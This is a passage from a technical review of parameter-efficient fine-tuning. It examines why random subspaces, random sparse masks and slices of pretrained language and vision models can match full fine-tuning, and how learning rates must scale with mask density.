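In an invented example, the loss is a bowl with one steep direction, of curvature 1,000, and 1,000 gentle directions of curvature 1. The solution is at distance 1 from the start, and a loss within 1 of the minimum is good enough. If the solution lies along a gentle direction, the start already qualifies, because its loss is only 0.5 above the minimum. If it lies along the steep direction, the starting loss is 500 above the minimum, and the formula gives a threshold of 334 random directions. So many are needed because each random direction also moves the model along the gentle directions, and it takes hundreds of them to cancel these side effects.

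Cheng and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic bowls. When they kept the curvatures and the distance fixed and changed only the direction of the solution, the measured threshold changed by a factor of up to 37. Across 30 combinations of curvature and direction, the prediction had a median error of 0.45% and a maximum error of 5.36%. The number of parameters mattered much less. With 128 steep directions, the threshold stayed at about 114 as the number of parameters rose from 1,024 to 16,384.

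They then measured the curvature of small trained networks and repeated the test in six cases, where the predictions were within 1%. Starting closer to the solution did not always help. In one image network, a starting point half as far away needed 744 directions instead of 431. These tests solve the bowl problem exactly and involve no training inside the subspace. The formula also needs an estimate of where the solution lies, which usually means a short pilot run. For a network of 6,634 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, half of the real training runs succeeded at 939 directions. A simpler version of the prediction, which uses only curvature and distance, gave 2,779 or 3,353 directions depending on how they estimated the two. This was about three times too high, although the type of random directions also differed.

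In the real training runs, Cheng and colleagues counted a run as successful if its training loss came within 0.05 of the loss from full training. These are the subspace sizes at which half the runs succeeded, using random normal directions drawn separately for each layer:

| Network and task | Parameters the subspace covers | Directions needed | Share of those parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 6,634 | 939 | 14% |
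| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 19,466 | 6,144 | 32% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 1,806,538 | about 600 | 0.03% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 1,823,908 | about 3,100 | 0.17% |
| bert-tiny, film reviews (SST-2) | 413,314 | 1,792 | 0.43% |

Only bert-tiny, a very small language model, started from pretrained weights. Its embeddings stayed frozen, so the subspace covers 413,314 of its 4.4 million parameters. With a faster type of structured random directions, the threshold was 2,560 dimensions, or 0.62% of those parameters. Cheng and colleagues did not apply their formula to this model, so the result shows a sharp transition but doesn't test the explanation for it. They warn against generalising to large language models from one small model on one task.

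ViT-Tiny, an image model trained from scratch, reached only 35.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14.25% on CIFAR-100 with full training. This set an easy target for the subspaces, so the small shares for ViT-Tiny are not evidence that the task is unusually easy. A better-tuned full run did much better. With ResNet-18, a larger image network, better tuning lowered the target loss so far that none of the subspace sizes in the original test could reach it. The training method also matters, since plain gradient descent with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many directions as AdamW on the small convolutional network.

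### Random masks in a linear model

Gordon's theorem averages over every possible orientation of a subspace, but masks have only a few of those orientations. The best explanation of why random masks work comes from a simpler model whose output changes in proportion to changes in its parameters. A neural network behaves roughly like this while its weights stay close to their starting values.

In this setting, fine-tuning is linear regression. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ training examples and one column for each of $D$ parameters, where each entry is the effect of that parameter on that example's output. The course of training depends on the matrix $K = XX^\top$, which has one entry for each pair of examples. The entry for examples $a$ and $b$ is

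$$K_{ab}=\sum_{j=1}^{D} X_{aj}X_{bj}$$

Each parameter adds one term to the sum. A random mask keeps each term with probability $p$, so the masked sum is about $p$ times the full sum, provided that no small group of parameters contributes most of the total.

Suppose a million parameters each contribute equally to an entry and the mask keeps 0.1% of them. It will keep 1,000, give or take 32, so the masked sum will usually be within a few percent of a thousandth of the original. If instead ten of the million parameters supply half of the total, a random mask misses all ten about 99% of the time, and the masked sum is then about half its expected value. In the remaining 1%, the mask usually catches one of the ten, and the sum is about 50 times its expected value.

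Xu and Zhang prove a version of this. If every entry of $X$ is between 0 and a fixed bound, which rules out dominant parameters, then with high probability the curvatures of the masked problem equal $p$ times the original ones, up to an error that grows like $\sqrt D$. The sum of the curvatures is proportional to $D$, so with a fixed number of examples the relative error shrinks as the model grows.

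If the whole matrix shrinks by the same factor, the masked model can learn the same thing as the full one. Let $y$ be the errors that the pretrained model makes on the training examples, and let $k$ hold the sums that link a new example to each of them. Training all the parameters by gradient descent corrects the output on the new example by $k^\top K^{-1}y$. Under the mask, $k$ and $K$ both shrink by $p$, and the correction becomes

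$$(pk)^\top (pK)^{-1} y = k^\top K^{-1} y$$

The two factors cancel, so in the linear model nearly every random mask leads to almost the same predictions as full fine-tuning, even though different masks change different parameters.

The shrinking does change how training should proceed. Xu and Zhang show that gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate inversely proportional to the largest curvature, so with 0.1% of the parameters trainable, the rate can be about 1,000 times higher. They also show that the solution moves further from the pretrained weights as the curvatures shrink, as happened in the ten-block problem. Measurements on real language models agree with both results. Sparser masks lowered the largest curvature, and training under them ended further from the pretrained weights even though fewer parameters had moved. On film-review classification with Llama2-7B, the best learning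 rate rose from 0.0001 with 1% of the parameters trainable to 0.001 with 0.1% and 0.01 with 0.01%, as the theory predicts, although these runs used AdamW, not gradient descent. Low rates also worked if training went on for longer, so when sparse masks fail at ordinary learning rates, it is mostly because training stops too early.

The proven guarantee does not cover the experiments it is meant to explain. Its error term grows with the number of examples, as $n^{3/2}$. With 1,000 examples and 1.3 billion parameters, the size of Xu and Zhang's middle experiment, the permitted error is more than twice a thousandth of the largest possible curvature, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a 0.1% mask on that model. Real sampling errors are probably much smaller than this worst case, but only experiments can show that. Sampling error matters most for the weakest curvatures, because even a small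 error can exceed them, and they correspond to the patterns in the data that are slowest to learn. The linear approximation is also least accurate for the sparsest masks, where the parameters have to move furthest.

A mask also works better when its trainable entries are well scattered. Xu and Zhang tried a *structured mask*, which makes whole columns of a weight matrix trainable instead of scattered entries. It scored lower than a random mask and got worse faster as the trainable fraction fell. They attribute this to random choices being spread evenly. The even spread probably matters because all the weights in a column multiply the same entry of the input, so training a few columns changes how the layer responds to only a few entries, while training scattered weights changes how it responds to nearly all of them.

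### Random changes near the pretrained weights

If good solutions are so common, one might find them without any training, simply by changing the weights at random and checking the result. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried this. They added a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of a pretrained model, and measured the *solution density*, the probability that such a change improves the score by at least a margin $m$:

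$$\delta(m)=P\left[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\right]$$

In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density of nearby weight changes that beat the original score rose steadily with model size. This held on mathematics and other tasks, and at every margin tested, including a gain of 5% in accuracy. The larger margins are more convincing, because a change that makes no real difference will beat the original score by a tiny amount about half the time. The smallest models mostly got worse when their weights were changed, while the largest had many better versions nearby.

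The improved versions were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola scored 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and changes that helped with one task often hurt another. The rankings of the changes on different tasks were less correlated in larger models.

RandOpt is a training method based on random guessing. It generates, for example, 5,000 random changes to a model's parameters, scores each on a small set of training problems, keeps the best 50, and combines the answers of the resulting models by vote. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat GRPO and other standard methods that used the same amount of training computation. Running the 50 models takes 50 times as much computation as running one, so the fairest comparisons are those in which the other methods also use a vote over 50 answers.

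This is evidence that improvements are common near the weights of a large pretrained model, but it is weaker evidence that solutions as good as full fine-tuning are common. Solution density counts any gain above the margin, which is a lower bar than d90. A vote among 50 models is also not a single point in parameter space, although Gan and Isola report that on some tasks the best single guess already did fairly well. RandOpt also involves some selection, because choosing the best of 5,000 guesses uses about 12 bits of information from the training problems. That is still very little, and it fits Morris and colleagues' finding that 13 trained numbers can make a large difference.

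Gan and Isola ran a small experiment to find out why good solutions are so common. They trained a simple network to continue curves such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, then changed its weights at random. Without pretraining, the changes barely affected its output. After pretraining on all the types of curve, different random changes made it continue the same opening in different ways, and some fitted a straight line much better than the original network did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued lines almost perfectly, so random changes could improve it very little. Random changes helped when the network had already learned several behaviours and only needed to favour one.

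The same may be true of some of the gains in language models. Gan and Isola caution that their benchmark scores can be sensitive to small changes in style and formatting, and they attribute RandOpt's gains, like those of some standard methods, partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting. If a model already produces the right answer but in a form the checker rejects, many unrelated small changes to its weights could fix the format. Learning something absent from pretraining would require the weights to meet many more conditions, so far fewer random choices would work.

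## Random masks in supervised fine-tuning

Xu and Zhang gave the first strong evidence that random masks work in language models, mainly because they tuned the learning rate separately for each mask size. They used three of Meta's open OPT language models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. Eight of their eleven datasets come from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The others are SST-2 (film reviews) and two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, in which the model writes out its answer. They trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset.

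The masks covered only the query and value matrices, and their sizes ranged from 10% down to 0.001% of the whole model. For every model, dataset and method, they tried six learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.1, trained with AdamW for five epochs and averaged three runs. These are the average scores over the eleven datasets:

| What training may change (share of the whole model) | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
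|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA (0.235%, 0.120% and 0.051%) | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random 10% | 63.29 | 71.67 | 76.57 |
| Random 1% | 62.47 | 71.29 | 75.91 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Training a random 0.001% of the parameters came within a point of full fine-tuning on OPT-13b but fell more than five points short on OPT-125m. Larger models do tolerate sparser masks, as Xu and Zhang conclude, but they did not need fewer trainable parameters. A mask of about 130,000 parameters is 0.1% of OPT-125m, 0.01% of OPT-1.3b and 0.001% of OPT-13b. With that mask size, the three models scored 0.3 points below, 0.2 above and 0.7 below full fine-tuning, respectively. With about 13,000 trainable parameters, OPT-125m scored 1.8 points below full fine-tuning and OPT-1.3b scored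 3.5 below. The number of trainable parameters therefore seems to matter more than the share.

Differences of a point or less in these averages mean little. On CB, one of the SuperGLUE datasets, OPT-13b scored 89.3 with a 10% mask but 76.2 with a 5% mask, for no obvious reason. That gap alone shifts the eleven-dataset average by 1.2 points. Without CB, the 0.001% mask trails full fine-tuning by 1.2 points instead of 0.7. Some datasets also can't be used to tell good training from bad. On ReCoRD, OPT-125m scored about 51 with every method, and on WSC it scored exactly 63.5 with most methods, which suggests that it always chose the more common answer.

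### Larger training sets, images and column masks

With more training data, the sparse masks fell behind. Xu and Zhang repeated two of the tasks with the full training sets, 67,300 examples for SST-2 and 27,300 for MultiRC, a reading task. For OPT-1.3b on MultiRC, the scores changed like this:

| What training may change | 1,000 examples | 27,300 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.6 | 81.2 |
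| Random 0.1% | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| Random 0.01% | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Random 0.001% | 59.0 | 72.2 |

Full fine-tuning gained 13.6 points from the extra data, but the 0.01% mask gained only 5.7. With 1,000 examples, that mask had seemed as good as full fine-tuning because neither had much data to learn from. Xu and Zhang attribute the gap to capacity, since larger datasets need more parameters. LoRA, at 0.12% of the model's parameter count, scored 78.3, below the 0.1% random mask. On SST-2, an easier task, even the 0.001% mask stayed within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning (94.8 against 95.1). Matching full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples is therefore weak evidence that a random mask would match it on a large training set, and the result also depends on the task.

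The same pattern appeared when Xu and Zhang fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions, on five classification tasks. This time they placed the masks in the feed-forward layers instead of the attention layers. A 1% mask came within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning on all five tasks. A 0.01% mask lost 0.5 points on handwritten digits and 3.4 points on satellite images.

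With OPT-13b, column-shaped masks averaged 74.90 with 0.1% of parameters trainable and 71.47 with 0.001%, against 75.83 and 75.15 for scattered masks. CB distorts this comparison too, because it accounts for the whole gap at 0.1%, and the two types of mask are level on the other ten datasets. At 0.001%, the gap without CB is still about 2.4 points. It is largest on two reading tasks, BoolQ and MultiRC, where column masks scored about 11 points lower than scattered masks. Scattering seems to matter mainly when very few parameters are trainable.

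### Why a sparser mask needs a larger learning rate

A short estimate explains why these results depend on the learning rate. The derivation is not Xu and Zhang's own, and it follows the same logic as the first-order argument that Chen and colleagues make for training a few blocks. Suppose that Adam moves each trainable parameter by the full learning rate $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss. If $g_j$ is the gradient of parameter $j$ and $S$ is the set of trainable parameters, one step lowers the loss by about

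$$\eta\sum_{j\in S}|g_j|$$

A random fraction $p$ of the parameters accounts for about a fraction $p$ of this sum, unless a few parameters dominate it. Each step therefore makes $p$ times as much progress, and the learning rate has to be about $1/p$ times larger to compensate, or 1,000 times larger for a 0.1% mask.

Such a large step would wreck full fine-tuning, but the next term in the expansion shows why a mask can survive it. That term is the error in the straight-line estimate:

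$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\sum_{i,j\in S}H_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

$H_{ij}$ is the curvature that links parameters $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ is the sign of $g_i$. A pair of different parameters counts only if both are trainable, which happens with probability $p^2$. Replacing $\eta$ with $\eta/p$ cancels the $p^2$, so these pairs contribute about as much error as in full fine-tuning. But the mask keeps a fraction $p$ of the terms with $i=j$, so at the higher rate their total grows by a factor of $1/p$. For very sparse masks, these terms could become the largest part of the error, and the best rate would then be lower than the rule predicts. Xu and Zhang's theorem on curvature also gives a limit proportional to $1/p$, though for plain gradient descent.

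The rule can be compared with the best learning rates that Xu and Zhang found for Llama2-7B, where they searched a finer set of values, up to 0.5:

| Task | Everything | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| WiC | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| RTE | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| COPA | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

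On SST-2, the best learning rates for the 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% masks were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times the rate for full fine-tuning, as the rule predicts. For the 0.001% mask, the rule predicts 0.1 and the best rate was 0.05. The other tasks follow the rule more loosely. If it held exactly, the learning rate times the trainable fraction would be constant. Across all four tasks, this product stays between 0.0000002 and 0.000002 for the masks, although the fraction varies by a factor of 1,000. On RTE, the best rate for full fine-tuning was ten times the rate predicted from the masks. On the other three tasks, it was the lowest rate in the search, so a lower one might have been better.

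The learning-rate search for the OPT models stopped at 0.1. With 0.001% of parameters trainable, 0.1 was the best learning rate on nine of the eleven datasets for OPT-13b and on seven for OPT-125m, so a higher rate might have improved these scores. This limit could explain part of OPT-125m's fall to 57.03. OPT-1.3b's average also fell, by 3.5 points, but its best rate was 0.01 on seven datasets, well inside the search range, so the more likely cause is that the mask had too few parameters.

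A sparse mask hardly trains at a learning rate chosen for full fine-tuning. The OPT experiments train on 1,000 examples in batches of eight for five epochs, or 625 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which was often best for full fine-tuning, a weight moves by at most about 0.0006 over the whole run. At that rate, a 0.1% mask makes about a thousandth as much progress per step as full fine-tuning, so the model barely improves. A reader could easily mistake this result for evidence that the mask contained the wrong parameters.

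Xu and Zhang write that earlier research usually treated random masks as a weak baseline. They did not rerun those comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the weakness came from the learning rate. But the estimate suggests that using the same learning rate for both kinds of mask favours selected ones. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021), for example, selects the parameters with the most Fisher information, which tend to have large gradients. If a selected 0.1% of parameters held 5% of the summed gradient sizes, it would need a learning rate 20 times that of full fine-tuning, while a random 0.1% would need 1,000 times. Sparser random masks also needed higher rates in the reinforcement-learning experiments in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026).

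### Gemma and Mistral

Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, tested random masks on two newer models, Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. Their method, SpaRTA, spreads the trainable parameters across every layer except the embeddings, which stay frozen. It also replaces the model's output layer with a small classifier and trains the whole classifier. Part of any gain therefore comes from the classifier, so the right baseline is a model with only the classifier trained.

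Training only the classifier is already a strong baseline on IMDB, a set of film reviews with 20,000 test examples. For Mistral, it gave 94.9% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for full fine-tuning and 97.3% for training a random 0.05% of the parameters. For Gemma, the figures were 93.6%, 96.9% and 96.3%. The random masks closed most of a gap of only about three points.

The seven GLUE tasks leave more room for improvement. Rios and colleagues capped the training sets at 100,000 examples. Averaging their scores for the base models, meaning the versions without instruction tuning, gives:

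| What training may change | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| Random 5% | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Random 0.5% | 83.4 | 88.2 |
| Random 0.037% (Gemma) or 0.048% (Mistral) | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| LoRA, about the same number as the smallest mask | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| Classifier only | 66.2 | 75.3 |

With Mistral, training 3.5 million random parameters scored within a point of both full fine-tuning and LoRA. With Gemma, a random mask of about 800,000 parameters scored almost ten points lower than full fine-tuning. Most of that gap came from the tasks with the smallest training sets. The mask scored 22 points lower on RTE (2,182 examples), 18 lower on CoLA (7,551) and 16 lower on MRPC (3,668), but only 0.5 to 5 points lower on the four tasks with more than 66,000 examples. On RTE and MRPC it did no better than training the classifier alone.

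Gemma's mask failed on the small datasets, which looks more like training that stopped too early than a shortage of parameters. A shortage should show up on the large datasets, as it did for OPT-1.3b on MultiRC. For GLUE, Rios and colleagues trained for two epochs and searched learning rates up to 0.001. If full fine-tuning works best at around 0.00001, the value they used for Gemma on IMDB, the rule above puts the best rate for a 0.037% mask near 0.027, far above the range they searched. Nobody has rerun the experiment at that rate, so this explanation is a guess. The instruction-tuned Gemma, whose classifier starts from the model's existing output weights instead of random ones, lost only about two points with a mask of the same size.

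Their IMDB results also show that a mask can do well at learning rates far below what the rule gives. Gemma's learning rate for the 0.05% mask was only six times its rate for full fine-tuning, while the rule gives about 2,000 times. The rule estimates the learning rate at which a mask would learn as fast as full fine-tuning, and an easy task may not require learning that fast.

In the published abstract, Rios and colleagues conclude that the number of trainable parameters matters for such methods, not the structure of the change. Mistral's results support this, but Gemma's don't, because LoRA beat the smallest mask by 8.5 points with about the same number of parameters. The two methods also trained different parts of the model, since LoRA changed only the query and value matrices. Rios and colleagues also compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned releases of both models and found that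 the changes to every feed-forward matrix had full rank, which counts against the idea that the change has to be low-rank.

Rios and colleagues also trained Gemma separately on SST-2 and on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, with 1% of the parameters trainable each time. They then added both sparse changes to the pretrained model, keeping a separate classifier for each task. Accuracy went from 96.3% to 96.7% on SST-2 and from 82.7% to 84.4% on CoLA. Two 1% masks drawn independently share only about 1% of their positions, so the changes would have overlapped very little. This is a single pair of easy tasks, but it shows that a model can combine two skills learned in parameters chosen without regard to either task.

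### Slices that move during training

In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) train blocks of neighbouring rows or columns, called slices. They claim that training any wide enough slice of a pretrained weight matrix, with all other weights frozen, lowers the loss, and that training a few slices spread across the layers can match full fine-tuning. They attribute this to two properties of pretrained models.

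One is *spectral balance*. Cut a weight matrix into equal blocks $W_1,\dots,W_k$ and compute the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_g=W_gW_g^\top$ for each block. These describe how strongly the block acts along each of its main directions, and their sum is the sum of the block's squared weights. The matrix is balanced if every block has about the same average eigenvalue and if, for any two blocks $g$ and $g'$,

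$$\max_i\frac{|\lambda_i(\Sigma_g)-\lambda_i(\Sigma_{g'})|}{\lambda_i(\Sigma_{g'})}\le\rho$$

for some small $\rho$. In RoBERTa-base, Kowsher and colleagues measured average differences of only 0.001 to 0.003 between blocks, for feed-forward, key, query and value matrices. The other property is that the model's internal features already vary mostly along a few directions that are useful for the task. A slice at least as wide as the number of those directions should then be able to affect them.

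Their theorem proves less than the claim. It shows that such a slice has a non-zero gradient, so a small enough step lowers the loss, but the same is true of almost every parameter in a network. Matching full fine-tuning requires the further assumption that several slices together can reach every direction the task needs. Spectral balance compares the sizes of the blocks' eigenvalues but not their eigenvectors, so two balanced blocks could still affect a given task by different amounts.

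The experiments support the claim better. With slices five rows or columns wide, accuracy stayed within 1% of the reference wherever the slice was in the matrix. Accuracy was also nearly identical whether the slices held the most important weights, the least important ones, a mixture or a random choice. Kowsher and colleagues measured importance with Wanda, a score that multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input.

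The full method moves the slice during training. About every 500 steps, it freezes the current slice at its learned values and starts training the next, moving five to ten times in all. On seven image tasks with a vision transformer, training five-row slices averaged 88.85%, compared with 88.08% for LoRA and 84.93% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored lowest of all the methods in that comparison, so it was an easy baseline to beat. On five sets of mathematics problems with a Llama 3 model, the best version of SliceFine averaged 82.13% and LoRA 80.32%, but there is no full fine-tuning score for comparison.

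Because the slices move, the parameter counts in these comparisons understate how many weights training changed. SliceFine's count of 415,000 trainable parameters for the image tasks covers only the slices active at one time. Ten moves to fresh positions would change up to eleven times as many weights, about 4.6 million of the model's 86 million. Scattered masks can reach a larger share of the model. If training drew a new random 10% mask ten times, about 65% of the weights would be trainable at some point. Kowsher and colleagues found that random placements did about as well as an orderly sweep, but a run that keeps changing its mask can't show that any single mask is enough. The test with slices at different positions is more relevant to that question.

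### A task the model could not already do

Training on most of these tasks may only have to bring out abilities that the model already has. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (Retault and Berreby, 2025) uses a task far from what a language model learns in pretraining. Retault and Berreby turned pictures of handwritten digits into 28 rows of 28 numerals, each giving the brightness of one pixel, and asked SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to name the digit. Before fine-tuning, it got about 9% right, no better than guessing, and 10% with five worked examples in the prompt.

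Training a change to all the weights in a model's linear layers brought accuracy to 99.05%. Retault and Berreby then removed most of the trainable entries in four rounds, keeping those that had grown largest, until 3.46% remained. Training with a random mask of the same size also worked, though not as well as training without pruning. The selected mask lost accuracy in each round and ended only slightly above the random one. Neither mask much reduced the model's scores on three other benchmarks, although they ran each benchmark only once.

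Training a random set of parameters can therefore teach a model something it could not do before, at least with a mask of this size. The 3.46% mask left more than 50 million parameters trainable, about 400 times as many as the smallest mask for OPT-13b.

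## Random masks in reinforcement learning

Random masks also work in reinforcement learning, although the first evidence seemed to suggest that a pretrained model contains one small network that training has to find. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. When they retrained just those parameters and froze the rest, they recovered the full result. They also found that runs with different seeds, data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of parameters.

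### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues ran the retraining experiment with two algorithms. DPO trains the model on pairs of existing answers, one preferred to the other. PRIME has the model write its own answers to mathematics problems, as in RLVR, and adds a reward model that scores the steps. With each algorithm, they ran full fine-tuning and marked every weight that changed. They then repeated the run from the starting model with the same data, settings and number of steps, updating only the marked weights.

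The retrained models did at least as well as the originals. With DPO, they averaged 41.9 over five reasoning and knowledge tests, against 40.3 for full fine-tuning. With PRIME, they scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 69.8%. That gap is 12 problems, about what chance would produce between two equally good models.

The two models in each pair also had very similar weights, with 94.0% matching to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of this agreement arises because the second run froze every weight that the first had left unchanged. If those were about 80% of the total, as in the released DPO and PRIME models, then roughly 70% of the weights that could move matched for DPO and 50% for PRIME. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this is a lenient test, because at the learning rate of 0.0000005 a weight needs about 200 full steps in one direction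 to move that far.

The experiment shows that training only the changed weights is enough. It doesn't show that a random set of the same size would do worse, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not train one.

Their evidence on overlap does include a chance baseline. If one run changes 36.7% of all weights, it should by luck also change 36.7% of whatever another run changed. The real figures were higher:

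| What differed between runs A and B | Share of A's changed weights that B also changed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% |

The overlap between the sets of changed weights is 1.6 to 2.6 times what chance predicts, but the starting model can influence which weights change for reasons unrelated to any skill. Large weights rarely change visibly because of 16-bit rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate from the sizes of the weights alone that 95% to 98% of them will look unchanged after one step at a learning rate of 0.000003. Every run from the same model starts with the same large weights, so the changed sets would overlap more than chance predicts even if the runs had unrelated gradients.

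Zhu and colleagues found more direct evidence by rotating the model's weights in a way that changed the individual values but not the model's outputs. After the rotation, the overlap between runs disappeared. Which weights change therefore depends on how the network's calculations are divided among individual weights, not only on what the network can do.

The figure of 5% to 30% also depends heavily on the tolerance of 0.00001. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share of weights that changed in the checkpoints Mukherjee and colleagues examined ranges from 12% to 50%, and in one model it rises from 4% to 28%. Other training methods can also change only a small share of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the model itself changed about 9% of them, while DPO on unfamiliar answers changed more than 90%. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the share depends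 mostly on how closely the training data resemble the model's own output.

### Twenty random masks

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov ran the missing comparison in a different setting, training small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and using random masks from the start. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K and its instruction-tuned version on Alphabet Sort, where the model sorts a growing list of names over two turns of conversation. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on GSM8K and MATH-500. Runs lasted 100 steps, or 150 for Alphabet Sort.

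Each mask selects the same fraction of every weight matrix, so it cannot miss a whole layer, which is how small random masks fail in the ten-block problem. All runs used the same training seed, so differences between masked runs of the same size and learning rate come mostly from the mask. However, the comparison does not show how much full fine-tuning varies from seed to seed.

The paper tests 20 random masks for each model and task, with 1% of the parameters trainable. It is inconsistent about how many succeeded. One passage says that "nearly all" masks matched or beat full fine-tuning, another gives a success rate of 20 out of 20, and the abstract says that all succeeded. The scores appear only as plotted curves, with no stated threshold for success, so readers can't count the successes themselves. The discrepancy matters little, because 18 successes out of 20 would still mean that most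 random masks work, and even 20 out of 20 would be consistent with one mask in seven failing.

The claim that masked runs "match or exceed" full fine-tuning depends on how well the full runs were trained. They used a learning rate of 0.000001 for 100 or 150 steps, while Miahi and Belilovsky trained Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes on MATH at three times that rate for 400 steps. The full runs may have stopped well short of what the models could reach, which would make a masked run that learns quickly look better than it should. The 1,000-example experiments in supervised fine-tuning had a similar weakness, and there the sparsest masks fell behind once full fine-tuning had more training data.

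### How much two random masks overlap

Adewuyi and colleagues stress that their successful masks hardly overlap. They measure this by Jaccard similarity, the number of parameters in both masks divided by the number in at least one. For a model with $D$ parameters and two independent masks of density $p$, the expected numbers are $p^2D$ and $2pD-p^2D$, so

$$J\approx\frac{p^2D}{2pD-p^2D}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

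At $p=0.01$ the formula gives 0.00503, which matches the overlap measured for the larger model. The overlaps for the smaller masks were also close to the formula. The low overlap therefore follows from drawing masks at random and can be calculated without training a model. The experiment's new finding is that all, or nearly all, of the masks work despite having so little in common.

For the 0.5B model, a 1% mask has 4.9 million parameters, and two such masks share about 49,000 of them. These shared parameters are unlikely to explain why both masks train successfully, because they make up only 0.01% of the model, and training fails with random masks of about that size. Three masks share about 490 parameters, and five usually share none, so no single weight can be necessary for these tasks. However, every mask contains 1% of each layer, so a particular layer or matrix may still have to be trainable.

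This overlap is not directly comparable to the 60% that Mukherjee and colleagues found between runs. They measured the overlap between weights that changed in unrestricted training, whereas the Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between weights that a random draw allowed to change. Both results can be true, because a starting model can favour certain weights when everything is trainable and still learn the task when most of those weights are frozen.

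### Smaller masks and larger learning rates

Adewuyi and colleagues then tried five masks at each of several smaller sizes. From 1% down to 0.05% of the parameters, the average score matched full fine-tuning, beat it or fell slightly short. At 0.01% it dropped sharply, and below that training collapsed. They chose learning rates from a sweep. The step-size rule from supervised fine-tuning says that the rate should rise in proportion to $1/p$, and the table compares its predictions with the rates they used, starting from 0.000001 for full fine-tuning:

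| Share trainable | Parameters (0.5B / 1.5B) | Rate predicted by the rule | Rate used, 0.5B | Rate used, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 million / 15 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 2.4 million / 7.7 million | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 490,000 / 1.5 million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 247,000 / 770,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 49,000 / 150,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
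| 0.001% | 4,000 / 15,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The learning rates agree with the rule to within a factor of two for mask densities down to 0.05%. At 0.01% and below, they are 2.5 to 20 times lower than predicted, and these are also the masks that fail. If higher rates did worse in the sweep, it was probably because very large steps on a few parameters are unstable. Any rate low enough to be stable would then be too low for the masked model to learn fast enough.

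Adewuyi and colleagues saw more runs collapse with masks than with full fine-tuning, especially at the sparsest settings. They attribute the large spread between masks at those settings to these collapses, but do not say how many runs collapsed.

They suggest that the consistent failure point reveals a minimum number of trainable dimensions for RLVR, but the data can't establish this. The mask sizes on either side of the drop differ by a factor of five and the two models' sizes by only a factor of three, so the limit could be either a fixed share of the model's parameters or a fixed number of them. The limit was also measured only for random masks under one training recipe. Morris and colleagues got much of the gain of full fine-tuning on larger Qwen models with as few as 13 trained numbers, using directions built from the pretrained weights.

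### Few important directions, shared by many parameters

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their results by the size of each training step. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR keeps this distance small at every step, even without a penalty for it, because the model trains on its own answers and the algorithm clips large changes in their probabilities. For a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters, the divergence is approximately

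$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue shows how strongly a move along that direction changes the model's output probabilities. The argument makes three assumptions about $F$ and the step:

- A few directions dominate. The largest $r$ eigenvalues add up to nearly the whole sum, with $r$ far smaller than $D$.
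- No direction depends heavily on a few parameters. In an eigenvector of length one, no entry is larger than $\mu/\sqrt D$ for some modest constant $\mu$. If all parameters took part equally, every entry would have size $1/\sqrt D$.
- Each step is short enough for the approximation above to hold.

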